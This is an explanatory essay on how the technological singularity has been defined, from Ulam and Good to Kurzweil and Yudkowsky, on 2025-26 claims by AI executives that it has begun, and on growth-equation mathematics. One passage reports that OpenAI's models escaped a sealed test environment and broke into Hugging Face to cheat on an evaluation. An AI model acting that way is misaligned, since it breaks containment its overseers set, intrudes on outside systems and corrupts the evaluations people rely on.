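# Defining the technological singularity by rates of change: capability curves, feedback loops and reorganised production

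## What "singularity" has meant since 1958

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period when technical progress becomes so fast, or its results so strange, that past experience is no longer a guide to what comes next. Most versions centre on machines more intelligent than people. The word has no settled definition. Writers have used it for the limit of what anyone can predict, for a long trend that keeps speeding up, and for a process in which intelligent machines build more intelligent ones. In 2026 several heads of AI companies said that the singularity had begun. Whether that is true, and whether evidence could even count for or against it, depends on which meaning they had in mind.

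Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ over which tasks count and how well a system must do them. Because AGI is a level of ability, a system could reach it while progress stayed slow, or progress could speed up for years before any system reached it.

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. For example, when a microphone is in front of a loudspeaker, it picks up a sound, the loudspeaker plays it, and the microphone picks it up again. With the volume low, each pass might return half the strength of the one before, and the sound dies away after a few passes. If the volume is raised until each pass returns 1.1 times as much, the equipment howls. The sound is 2.6 times as strong after ten passes and 117 times as strong after fifty, until the amplifier reaches full power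 and the howl stops growing. Knowing that a loop exists is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave. One also has to know how much comes back on each pass and how long a pass takes.

Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI helps make more capable AI, though people may still do most of the work. An AI system that writes a tenth of its successor's code is already part of such a loop, but the loop may still be the kind that dies away.

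### From an obituary to three schools

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technological change through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on the theory of computing, among much else, and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, written for American mathematicians, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

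Ulam gave the idea one sentence. It named no cause or date, and nobody could use it to decide whether the singularity had started. He didn't put the sentence in quotation marks, and nobody can now tell how much of the wording was von Neumann's. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who later did most to make the idea popular, nevertheless printed most of it in quotation marks as von Neumann's words in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function swings so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. If Ulam and von Neumann meant the term in that sense, they were picturing disorder more than growth, but Ulam does not explain which sense they meant.

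By 2007 people were using the word in so many ways that it irritated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory and dangers of advanced AI. In a post that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, he sorted these uses into three schools, which he named accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He gave each school a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim. He argued that the core claims support one another, that the strong claims tend to contradict one another, and that people who blend the schools lose the content of all three. Yudkowsky also credited the novelist Vernor Vinge with coining the term, but Ulam had used it in print in 1958, decades before Vinge tied it to superhuman intelligence.

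### A machine that designs machines

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician then working in Britain. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same again, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good favoured building one, and the paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early. Although nobody built one in the twentieth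 century, he had thought it more probable than not that somebody would.

Even if a machine can design a better one, the next improvement may be smaller or take longer. The easy improvements may go first, and the remaining ones may get harder faster than the designers get cleverer. Yudkowsky closed this gap in the argument with an explicit condition taken from nuclear physics. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that may split further atoms. The chain reaction grows if each fission causes more than one further fission on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. The strong claim of his third school is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

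If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 further improvements, the chain ends after about ten in total, including the first. At an average of 0.99, it ends after about a hundred. Above one, growth can continue until it meets some physical limit. Yudkowsky expected it to produce superintelligence, by which he meant minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones, before it reached that limit.

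Yudkowsky separately claimed that progress would speed up from the timescale of human neurons to that of transistors. His condition on the chain of improvements does not guarantee this. Suppose that each improvement triggers 1.1 more and that a round takes two years. After twenty years, a round would bring 2.6 times as many improvements as at the start. This chain would meet his condition, but for a long time it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth in a successful industry.

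In Good's wording, the intelligence explosion has begun when a machine that beats every person at every intellectual activity designs a better successor. This definition requires more than the feedback loop does, because a system that was bad at poetry but better than people at AI research could also design its successor. Under a less demanding definition, the explosion is a gradual process instead of an event, with machines doing some of the design work and then more of it. Kurzweil pointed out in 2001 that people were already using computer-assisted design tools to develop the next computers faster. No single day separates that arrangement from Good's. An outsider could in principle follow the change by tracking who does which part of the work and how quickly it gets done, but the companies that build the systems hold much of the evidence.

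### A horizon for prediction

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a novelist, took up Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence and considered how it would affect the people witnessing it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought greater-than-human intelligence would cause it, and listed four ways such intelligence could arise: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected such intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030.

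Vinge expected a break because of how evolution had gone. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, which tests changes in the world itself. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such tests at far higher speeds would be to people what people are to other animals. Science-fiction writers had noticed the consequence early, because their attempts at careful extrapolation ran into a steadily approaching barrier, "an opaque wall across the future".

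Vinge thought a singularity required more than fast technical progress. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge also thought that faster minds alone were not enough. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running at high speed, from a strong form that differs in kind, and he doubted that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. The distinction matters for prediction because people can at least imagine what a thousand clever engineers would do with more time.

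The strong form of the event-horizon claim is that the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated the reasoning with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. A person would have to play at its level to know where it would move. The example does not fully support the claim, because a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still predict, with some confidence, who will win.

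It is also hard to say what would count as crossing this horizon, because its position depends on the observer. An engineer inside an AI company and a farmer who has never used a chatbot could correctly place it in different decades. Researchers could score forecasts and look for a collapse in accuracy, but wars and market crashes also make forecasts fail. Anyone who says we have crossed the horizon and then describes the next ten years has abandoned the strong claim that the future beyond it is unpredictable.

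Vinge described signs that the singularity was or was not approaching, which an outsider could look for, unlike the horizon itself. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to a shrinking elite. He also expected ideas to spread faster. Radical ideas had once taken decades to become commonplace, and by 1993 he put the lag at about eighteen months, though he allowed that his own imagination might simply be ageing. If the singularity was not coming, people would have very powerful machines but nothing would ever wake up, and computer hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that kept it rising.

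### A trend that keeps speeding up

Kurzweil began from the historical record. He claimed that in all evolution, biological and technical, each stage produces more capable methods that the next stage uses, so the rate of progress grows exponentially, by a constant percentage in each period. He called this the law of accelerating returns. A particular technology follows an S-curve, with progress slow at first, then steep, then flat as it runs out of room to improve. But a new technology takes over when the old one levels off, and the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. Kurzweil's best evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote, across five successive technologies.

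He then extended the pattern to technology as a whole, where the evidence is much weaker. He estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. There is no agreed unit for "progress", and the figure is only as reliable as the assumed doubling it is based on.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition specifies no event that marks the period's start or end. The book dates the singularity to about 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructed the argument and found that this date seems to rest largely on an extrapolation of hardware prices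 and a guess at how much machine computation would severely disrupt society.

Kurzweil repeatedly denied that any quantity would become infinite, although the word "singularity" suggests it. In both the essay and the book he wrote that growth rates stay finite, though so large that the change looks like a rupture to people who have not enhanced their own minds. In his simple mathematical model, computing power is proportional to W, the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and W grows in proportion to computing power. Then dW/dt = cW for some constant c, so W grows exponentially. If spending on computing also rises exponentially, the percentage rate of growth itself keeps rising, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth. Both curves remain finite at every date. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) told a critic that his metaphor was the event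 horizon around a black hole, past which it is difficult to see, and that he had deliberately chosen "difficult" over "impossible".

Kurzweil thought such a period had already begun. "We are now in the early stages of this transition", he wrote in 2005, because the trends were reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable. This is the weakest part of his case, because an exponential curve has no knee. Any stretch of it looks like any other once the axes are rescaled, so the apparent bend depends on the scale of the graph. In his own parable, lily pads on a lake double every few days, and seven doublings after they cover just under one per cent of the water, they cover all of it. "Early" and "late" have a meaning there because the lake has a known size, but nobody knows the equivalent limit for technology.

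### Where the schools collide

| School | What it predicts | Event or process | What would count as a beginning | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology keeps advancing along smooth, usually exponential curves | Process | Nothing definite; the curve has no special point | The curves, wherever somebody measures them consistently |
| Event horizon | Forecasts fail once minds smarter than human ones exist | Event, relative to an observer | The arrival of such a mind | The signs of approach; hardly the horizon itself |
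| Intelligence explosion | Each improvement in intelligence triggers more than one further improvement | Event in Good's wording, otherwise a process | AI research that speeds up because of its own results | The loop's strength and pace, given data from inside AI companies |

Yudkowsky's example of a contradiction was someone who describes the year 2099 by extending the price curve of computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong event-horizon claim is right, this forecast is worthless, because it requires a human to predict what a smarter mind will do. The forecast would instead be too slow under the strong intelligence-explosion claim, which expects progress to outpace the old curve after that point. These two claims also contradict each other, since the intelligence-explosion claim predicts a rapid ascent to superintelligence, up to the limits of physics, in a future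 that the strong event-horizon claim holds to be unpredictable.

Kurzweil also expected machines to improve their own design in an ever faster cycle. In *The Six Epochs*, that cycle keeps the historical trend going once unaided human minds can no longer keep pace with it, whereas for Yudkowsky it breaks the trend. This disagreement can be tested by observation. If machines take over more of the work of AI research and the measured curves continue as before, that would support Kurzweil's view. If the curves bend upward by more than extra money and people can explain, that would support Yudkowsky's. If machines take over the work but the curves flatten because the remaining problems are harder, that would count against both.

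Yudkowsky also complained about definitions from which nothing follows. His example came from an old list of answers by the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts, which defined the singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest, just before it starts to slow. Such a moment may well exist, but the definition gives no reason to care about it, and nobody could recognise it until it had passed. The same complaint applies to anyone who says the singularity has begun and means only that a great deal is happening.

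### Signs that do not require a finished event

People can only tell that a singularity is under way from signs that are visible while it happens. Newer definitions use three such signs, each developed from the older ideas.

The sign closest to Kurzweil's idea of the singularity is a steepening capability curve, which plots a measure of what AI systems can do against the dates they appeared. The gain per month has to rise, so high scores or steady improvement are not enough. Even a steepening curve doesn't establish the cause, because a company that doubles its spending may steepen it without using its own AI systems to speed up the work.

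The definition based on shorter feedback loops descends from Good's. It concerns how long AI takes to contribute to better AI, which depends on the loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes loops through software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay, because each cycle requires only training new models, and it will probably be the first to be fully automated. Chip production has the longest delay, because it requires building factories. Progress might accelerate through software alone, only once AI also improves chip designs, or only when all three loops are running. A short loop can still die away if its feedback is weak, so its strength matters as well as its length.

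Reorganised production is the sign closest to Vinge's symptoms. It means that people have rearranged tasks, roles and supervision around AI, rather than adding AI as a tool to an unchanged process. A law firm that gives its clerks a drafting program has added a tool, whereas one that has the program do all the drafting, keeps two lawyers to check it and employs no clerks has reorganised. This sign is the easiest for an outsider to see, but it is the least directly tied to the mechanism, because firms can keep reorganising around a technology for years after it has stopped improving.

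## Who says it has begun, and what they mean

Most of the people who announced the singularity in 2025 and 2026 did not say which definition they were using. Their other statements usually show which one they meant, and it differs from speaker to speaker.

### Altman on paper and on air

In June 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". His main reason was a feedback loop in which researchers were using AI tools to find new ideas and build better AI systems. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but conceded in the same sentence that it was not the same as an AI system updating its own code without human involvement.

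Altman gave little evidence for the strength of this loop. He said scientists had told him that they were two or three times more productive than before AI, but he did not name them or explain how anyone had measured this. He said only that progress would look very different if AI let people do ten years of research in one year, or in a month. These claims, if true, show that a loop exists, but not whether it grows or dies away. Altman also pointed to two further loops. Income from AI was paying for data centres that ran more AI, and robots might soon build other robots and the factories that make chips.

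The phrase "event horizon" recalls Vinge's opaque wall, yet Altman made forecasts beyond it. He thought that systems with novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, that robots able to work in the physical world might arrive in 2027, and that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He described progress much as Kurzweil does, as an exponential that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". Such a curve has no knee, so no date on it marks the takeoff. The essay makes most sense as a claim that progress is fast and is driven in part by a feedback loop of unknown strength.

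On the Relentless podcast in July 2026, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, he added "This is the moment", and said that for the first time in more than a decade he was thinking about what comes next. The reported remarks did not include a definition. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, noted that the remark was looser than Altman's essay, and argued that his claim was about the word "singularity", not about a new capability.

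The physicist Alex Wissner-Gross treats the singularity as a period of time, which is one way to make sense of being "in" it. People could then be inside it while daily life looked normal. But anyone who claims to be inside it still has to say what marked its beginning.

### Huang, Hassabis and Musk

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, appears in lists of people who have declared the singularity, but his claim was about AGI. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026, he said he believed AGI had, in effect, already been achieved. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he has since dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". The two views are consistent, because AGI is a threshold of ability and reaching it implies nothing about the speed of change.

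In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran the AI laboratory Google DeepMind day to day, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". According to Shivam, he described the current progress of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, as a dress rehearsal. Hassabis was therefore claiming that we were at an early stage, with the singularity itself still ahead. This claim is cautious but very hard to prove wrong. It would be right if machines took over AI research in 2028, and it could still be defended if they did so in 2045, because "foothills" doesn't specify how long the early stage lasts.

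Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has made the claim most often. On 22 July 2026, three days before Altman's podcast, he replied to a post about recent advances in AI with "We are in the Singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* traces his claim to January and quotes a reason he gave that summer, that AI is "already superhuman at many things". That is not enough to show that the singularity has begun, because machines as simple as pocket calculators also outperform people at some tasks, such as long division.

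On 22 November Musk went further, writing that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to a Ticker News report reposted on a discussion forum by srmanuel (2026) in *Welcome to the Singularity*. This is the strongest threshold claim any of these speakers has made. According to the same report, he welcomed readers to the singularity because of a claimed 25-fold improvement in safety in a new version of Tesla's driving software. None of the definitions from Good to Kurzweil has anything to do with driving safety.

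### The autumn statements

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, defined the singularity in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. He described it as AI drastically speeding up science and technology as a whole, until people find it hard to keep up. He said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that this had begun. His evidence included AI contributions to long-standing problems in mathematics, viruses that biologists had designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI systems can operate remotely. The lecture was printed in *Import AI 477* without some ad-libbed remarks (Clark, 2026).

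These striking examples are the wrong kind of evidence for a claim about pace. Clark pointed out that research productivity has been falling for half a century while the number of researchers has grown. To show that AI has reversed this, he would need to compare output per researcher across many fields before and after researchers began using AI. His main conclusion was also a prediction, that people should expect science to speed up "in the coming years". He took his definition partly from Vinge, but the sentence he quoted begins with greater-than-human intelligence driving progress, while Clark described AI that extends human research and automates parts of it.

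His company's written position is narrower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". The two statements are compatible, because Clark was claiming that the trend is fast and Anthropic was denying that AI can already develop its successor without people. A central banker who heard "The singularity is here" in Bangkok could easily have thought Clark was claiming that it can.

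Google's leaders described a feedback loop that had already begun but still involved people. *2027*, a blog post by therandomarchivist, quotes the co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI (recursive self-improvement) treadmill". Two weeks later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up how Google trains and releases its models, and that he expected more of this over the next twelve months. Pichai's claim is modest and useful because it specifies what should change and over what period.

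Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the plainest claim that the feedback loop is already running. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026) reprinted an X user's post of 29 November with a clip of Schmidt. In the user's transcription, Schmidt called the rate at which recursive self-improvement was raising intelligence "so shocking, I can't keep up with it", and said "It's occurring now, this month." The wording is second-hand, so no single phrase should be given much weight.

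Schmidt has also used the term "recursive self-improvement" very loosely. In an unofficial transcript of a 2025 talk, *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, he says that computers were generating 10 to 20 per cent of the code in the research programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic, and then adds, "That's called recursive self improvement." City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control* quotes him saying that computers "are now doing self-improvement". Yet in a conversation at the Abundance Summit that The Singju Post transcribed, he was still predicting that the shift to recursive self-improvement would come in the next few years. By his 2025 standard, the loop had been running for at least a year when he said it was happening "this month". Only the rate could be new, and he gives no figure for it in that quotation.

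Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "Superintelligence is arriving". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he expected forthcoming models, not existing ones, to automate AI research. At an Amazon conference on 1 December, Altman made a claim similar to the one in his essay. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that he described how much progress had accelerated that year and said he expected it to accelerate again in 2027.

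| Claim | Who makes it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A fast trend | Altman in his essay and in December 2026; Clark | Capability or scientific output that grows no faster than before |
| A running loop | Brin, Pichai, Schmidt | AI does more of the research, but better models arrive no sooner than extra money and staff would explain |
| A threshold passed | Huang for AGI, Musk for superintelligence | Intellectual tasks that people still do better |
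| An early stage | Hassabis, Wang | Very little, until years later |

Altman's podcast remark could go in any of the four rows.

People who argue that the singularity has begun often treat evidence that a feedback loop exists as evidence that it is strong. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, rests his case on AI producing new knowledge, some of which then goes into building better AI. One of his examples is a proof that OpenAI released in October about multiplying matrices, the basic operation in modern AI. The number of operations needed to multiply two large square matrices grows as a power of their width, and the proof lowered the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. Doubling the width then multiplies the number of operations by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. But the exponent only describes growth as matrices become arbitrarily large. A method with a better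 exponent can have so much overhead that it is slower at every size a real chip will ever handle. The proof is new knowledge about an operation that AI depends on, but it does not follow that anyone can use it to build better AI.

### What the critics deny

In July *Business Insider* asked several researchers about Altman's remark, and Shivam collected their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he did not believe the threshold had been met and doubted that Altman believed it either. A month earlier Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a good reply if the singularity means Good's explosion, because someone who expects machines to be doing a large share of the research in two years' time cannot think the explosion is already under way. It does not affect the argument of Altman's essay, which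 needed only a fast trend, with people still doing most of the work.

Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville answered that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He was rejecting the accelerating-change definition, so he and Altman could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom granted that AI showed the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, which is close to Altman's "larval version", but he said it lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. The Week quotes him comparing today's AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) makes a similar point, that AI cannot yet learn on the run or make itself smarter. But recursive self-improvement does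 not require a model to change itself, because the improvement can appear in its successor. The lack of continual learning may weaken or slow this loop, but it doesn't show that the loop is absent.

Bostrom also compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a person notices no change on crossing the event horizon. This comparison makes Altman's claim harder to refute, but it also means that Altman cannot know the claim is true.

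Other replies were about whether AI has aims of its own. Days before the podcast appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman and took the break-in as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. He said these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto said that AI systems "do not want anything".

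Jackson's account of what happened is more convincing than Barrat's, but neither Jackson nor Agrawal addresses the claim about a feedback loop. Good's definition requires a machine that can design a better machine, and a machine that does so on someone's instructions still qualifies.

In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026), professors at the University of Sydney, argue against the idea of a threshold. The Week quotes them as saying there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They argue that AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, so the question of which is more intelligent has no answer. They think people imagine a ladder because the systems talk like us, which also makes a security failure at OpenAI sound like an awakening.

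This is a strong objection to Musk's "unequivocal" superintelligence, but a much weaker one to claims about rates of change. AI research is a particular set of tasks, and a system that fails at things a child can do might still speed it up a great deal. Good's definition doesn't need a single scale of intelligence either, because it compares machine and person one activity at a time and requires the machine to do better at every one.

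In August 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, published *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that none of the executives had said what they meant, and correctly noted that Altman's essay never defines its own title. He then considered possible definitions one by one. He argued that technology has not escaped human control, because people can still switch it off, and that nobody has merged with a computer, as Kurzweil expects people to do. He also argued that the promised age of abundance has not come, and that firms that boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly rehiring. To test whether AI had become Good's ultraintelligent machine, he used ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. By his count, current AI could do at most two of them.

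This works well against anyone who says we have already passed a threshold. But most of Marcus's tests are for the results of a singularity, such as abundance and lasting job losses, which could come years after the cause. He never asks whether AI is speeding up AI research, so his list cannot settle a claim that a feedback loop has just started. He seems to partly accept this when he calls Hassabis's "foothills" the safer description.

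The July and August replies also came before the autumn's announcements. Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that in November Anthropic acknowledged its pace of AI progress might be twice that of 2024 and 2025. Woodhouse concluded that Anthropic had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had not met the definition in *When AI builds itself*, which requires a system that can build its successor alone, and a doubled pace does not demonstrate that ability.

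Some of the people most worried about an intelligence explosion still placed it in the future that month. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expected much faster gains within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives two researchers' estimates of the chance that an explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put it at around 20 per cent, and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50.

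### Who gains from saying so

Marcus suggests that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job, and the speakers have a lot to gain. Axios reports that a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several colleagues to found another, Discovery Loop, with Google's backing. Such companies can raise more if investors think AI will soon be able to improve itself. Altman made his December remarks beside the head of Amazon's cloud business, at an event where their companies announced a wider partnership. In November, Schmidt complained that "our industry" markets its benefits terribly, according to TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*. Clark openly told his readers that he both narrates AI's progress and helps cause it.

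Not all incentives favour claiming that superintelligence is imminent, though, because such claims also attract regulators. After Wang's post, Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, neither of which would help Meta commercially. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at the large AI companies had already asked governments to prepare ways of slowing the work they are paid to do.

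Critics have stakes too. Marcus was scoring his own bet. Barrat, who agreed with Altman, has spent years warning about the danger he now says has arrived. Woodhouse made a video on the subject for the Midas Project, a campaign group.

If a person would say that the singularity has begun whether or not it had, their saying so is very weak evidence that they are right, and equally weak evidence that they are wrong. Marcus's bet does not make his count mistaken, and anyone else can check it by going through the ten tasks. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve a little more weight, such as when Huang, who sells the chips, calls the talk made up, or when Anthropic writes that it is not there yet. Even these call for some caution, because a company that markets itself as careful may also profit from sounding sober.

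## When a growth curve runs to infinity and when it does not

Many of the executives who announced the singularity were describing a fast trend. In mathematics, a growing quantity has a singularity only if it passes every finite level before some fixed date, so that its graph turns vertical there. Most fast growth never does this, and some growth that keeps speeding up doesn't either. Predicting the date of the singularity from a graph therefore requires knowing which kind of growth the graph shows, and a few years of data are rarely enough to tell.

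### The growth equation

Many mathematical models of recursive self-improvement start from one equation, in which the level a quantity has reached affects how fast it grows:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of AI systems, on whatever scale one measures it, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r is the strength of the feedback loop. When A rises by one per cent, dA/dt rises by about r per cent.

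If r is 0, capability has no effect on speed, so A grows in a straight line. If r is negative, each gain makes the next one slower. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than a straight line but slower than exponential. At r = 1/2, A grows with the square of time. At r = 1, speed is proportional to capability, so growth is exponential. The howling microphone is an example, and so is Yudkowsky's chain reaction if each improvement triggers 1.1 more and every round takes the same time. Above r = 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date.

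Suppose dA/dt = kA^r, where A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year. With r = 1, the solution is A = e^(0.1t), which is finite in every year. With r = 2, it is A = 1/(1 − 0.1t), and the denominator reaches zero in year 10. A takes 5 years to grow from 1 to 2, 2.5 years from 2 to 4, and 1.25 years from 4 to 8. Infinitely many doublings fit into ten years because each takes half as long as the one before.

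| Year | A if r = 1 | A if r = 2 | Yearly growth rate at that moment if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 | 20% |
| 8 | 2.23 | 5 | 50% |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 | 100% |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 | 1,000% |

After two years the curves are only about 2 per cent apart, and few measurements of AI are that precise. In practice the curves are even harder to tell apart, because nobody knows k in advance. Like the singular curve, an exponential that grows by 11.8 per cent a year starts at 1 and reaches 1.25 in year 2, and the two differ by only 0.6 per cent in year 1.

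The date could be far off even if r were reliably found to be above 1. With the same starting value and the same k, the curve reaches infinity in year 100 if r is 1.1 and in year 1,000 if r is 1.01.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In this equation, any r above 1 produces a singularity, so all growth that outpaces every exponential ends in one. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this comes from the form of the equation and isn't true of growth in general. He replaced kA^r with A log A, which makes the percentage growth rate log A. If A starts at A₀, above 1, this rate rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A is still finite on every date, because the solution is A₀^(e^t), an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially.

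Such an equation could describe a real process. In Ord's example, A is the number of AI researchers at work, and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another. He notes that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil preferred this form because it avoids infinity.

Ord's test works for any rule f(A) that gives the speed of growth at each level. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times for every level from the starting point upwards gives the time needed to reach infinity:

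t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If the total time is finite and f(A) stays above zero throughout, A has a singularity at that time. If the total grows without limit, there is no such date. In the worked example with r = 2, the total is exactly ten years. With r = 1, every tenfold gain takes another 23 years, and since there is no last tenfold gain, the total is infinite. For f(A) = A log A, the total grows as log(log A), extremely slowly but without limit. Squaring the logarithm, to give A(log A)², is enough to make the total finite.

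Ord concludes that local measurements cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of f, because the sum covers every level up to infinity and any measurement covers only a short stretch of them. A measured r above 1 is limited evidence for an explosion, since the relationship may change at higher levels. He adds that when a loop improves AI in separate steps, no amount of growth per step is enough unless the generation time, which is how long one turn of the loop takes, also shrinks towards zero.

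In the equation with kA^r, a rising growth rate always leads to a singularity, but other curves can have a rising growth rate and stay finite at every date. Suppose that a measure of AI capability, A, grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It reaches about 1,300 times its starting level after a year and about three trillion times after two.

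A truly singular curve can speed up much more gently at first. If the worked example ran in months instead of years, its growth rate would start at 10 per cent a month and take five months to reach 20 per cent. If both curves started at 1, it would fall behind Ord's curve early in the third month and stay behind until about two days before it went to infinity. Growth is singular only if the percentage rate passes every limit before a fixed date, and three months of rising rates cannot establish that.

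Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Exponential growth in nature is usually the first part of an S-curve, and singular growth would probably run into some limit too. A model of singular growth can still be useful if it predicts a long stretch of the rise better than an exponential does, but it must stop working by the date at which it predicts infinity.

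### How the scale changes the answer

Whether growth counts as exponential also depends on how it is measured. Chess Elo ratings are logarithmic. On the usual scale, every 400 points a player gains multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and some papers cite this as linear progress. Ord points out that the same programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, and there may be no fact about which scale is the natural one.

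Taking logarithms does not remove a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does so at the same date. The worked example with r = 2 reaches infinity in year 10 whether one plots A or log A. Taking logarithms can, however, make other super-exponential growth look quite ordinary. The logarithm of Ord's monthly curve, for example, is 0.05t², which is only quadratic.

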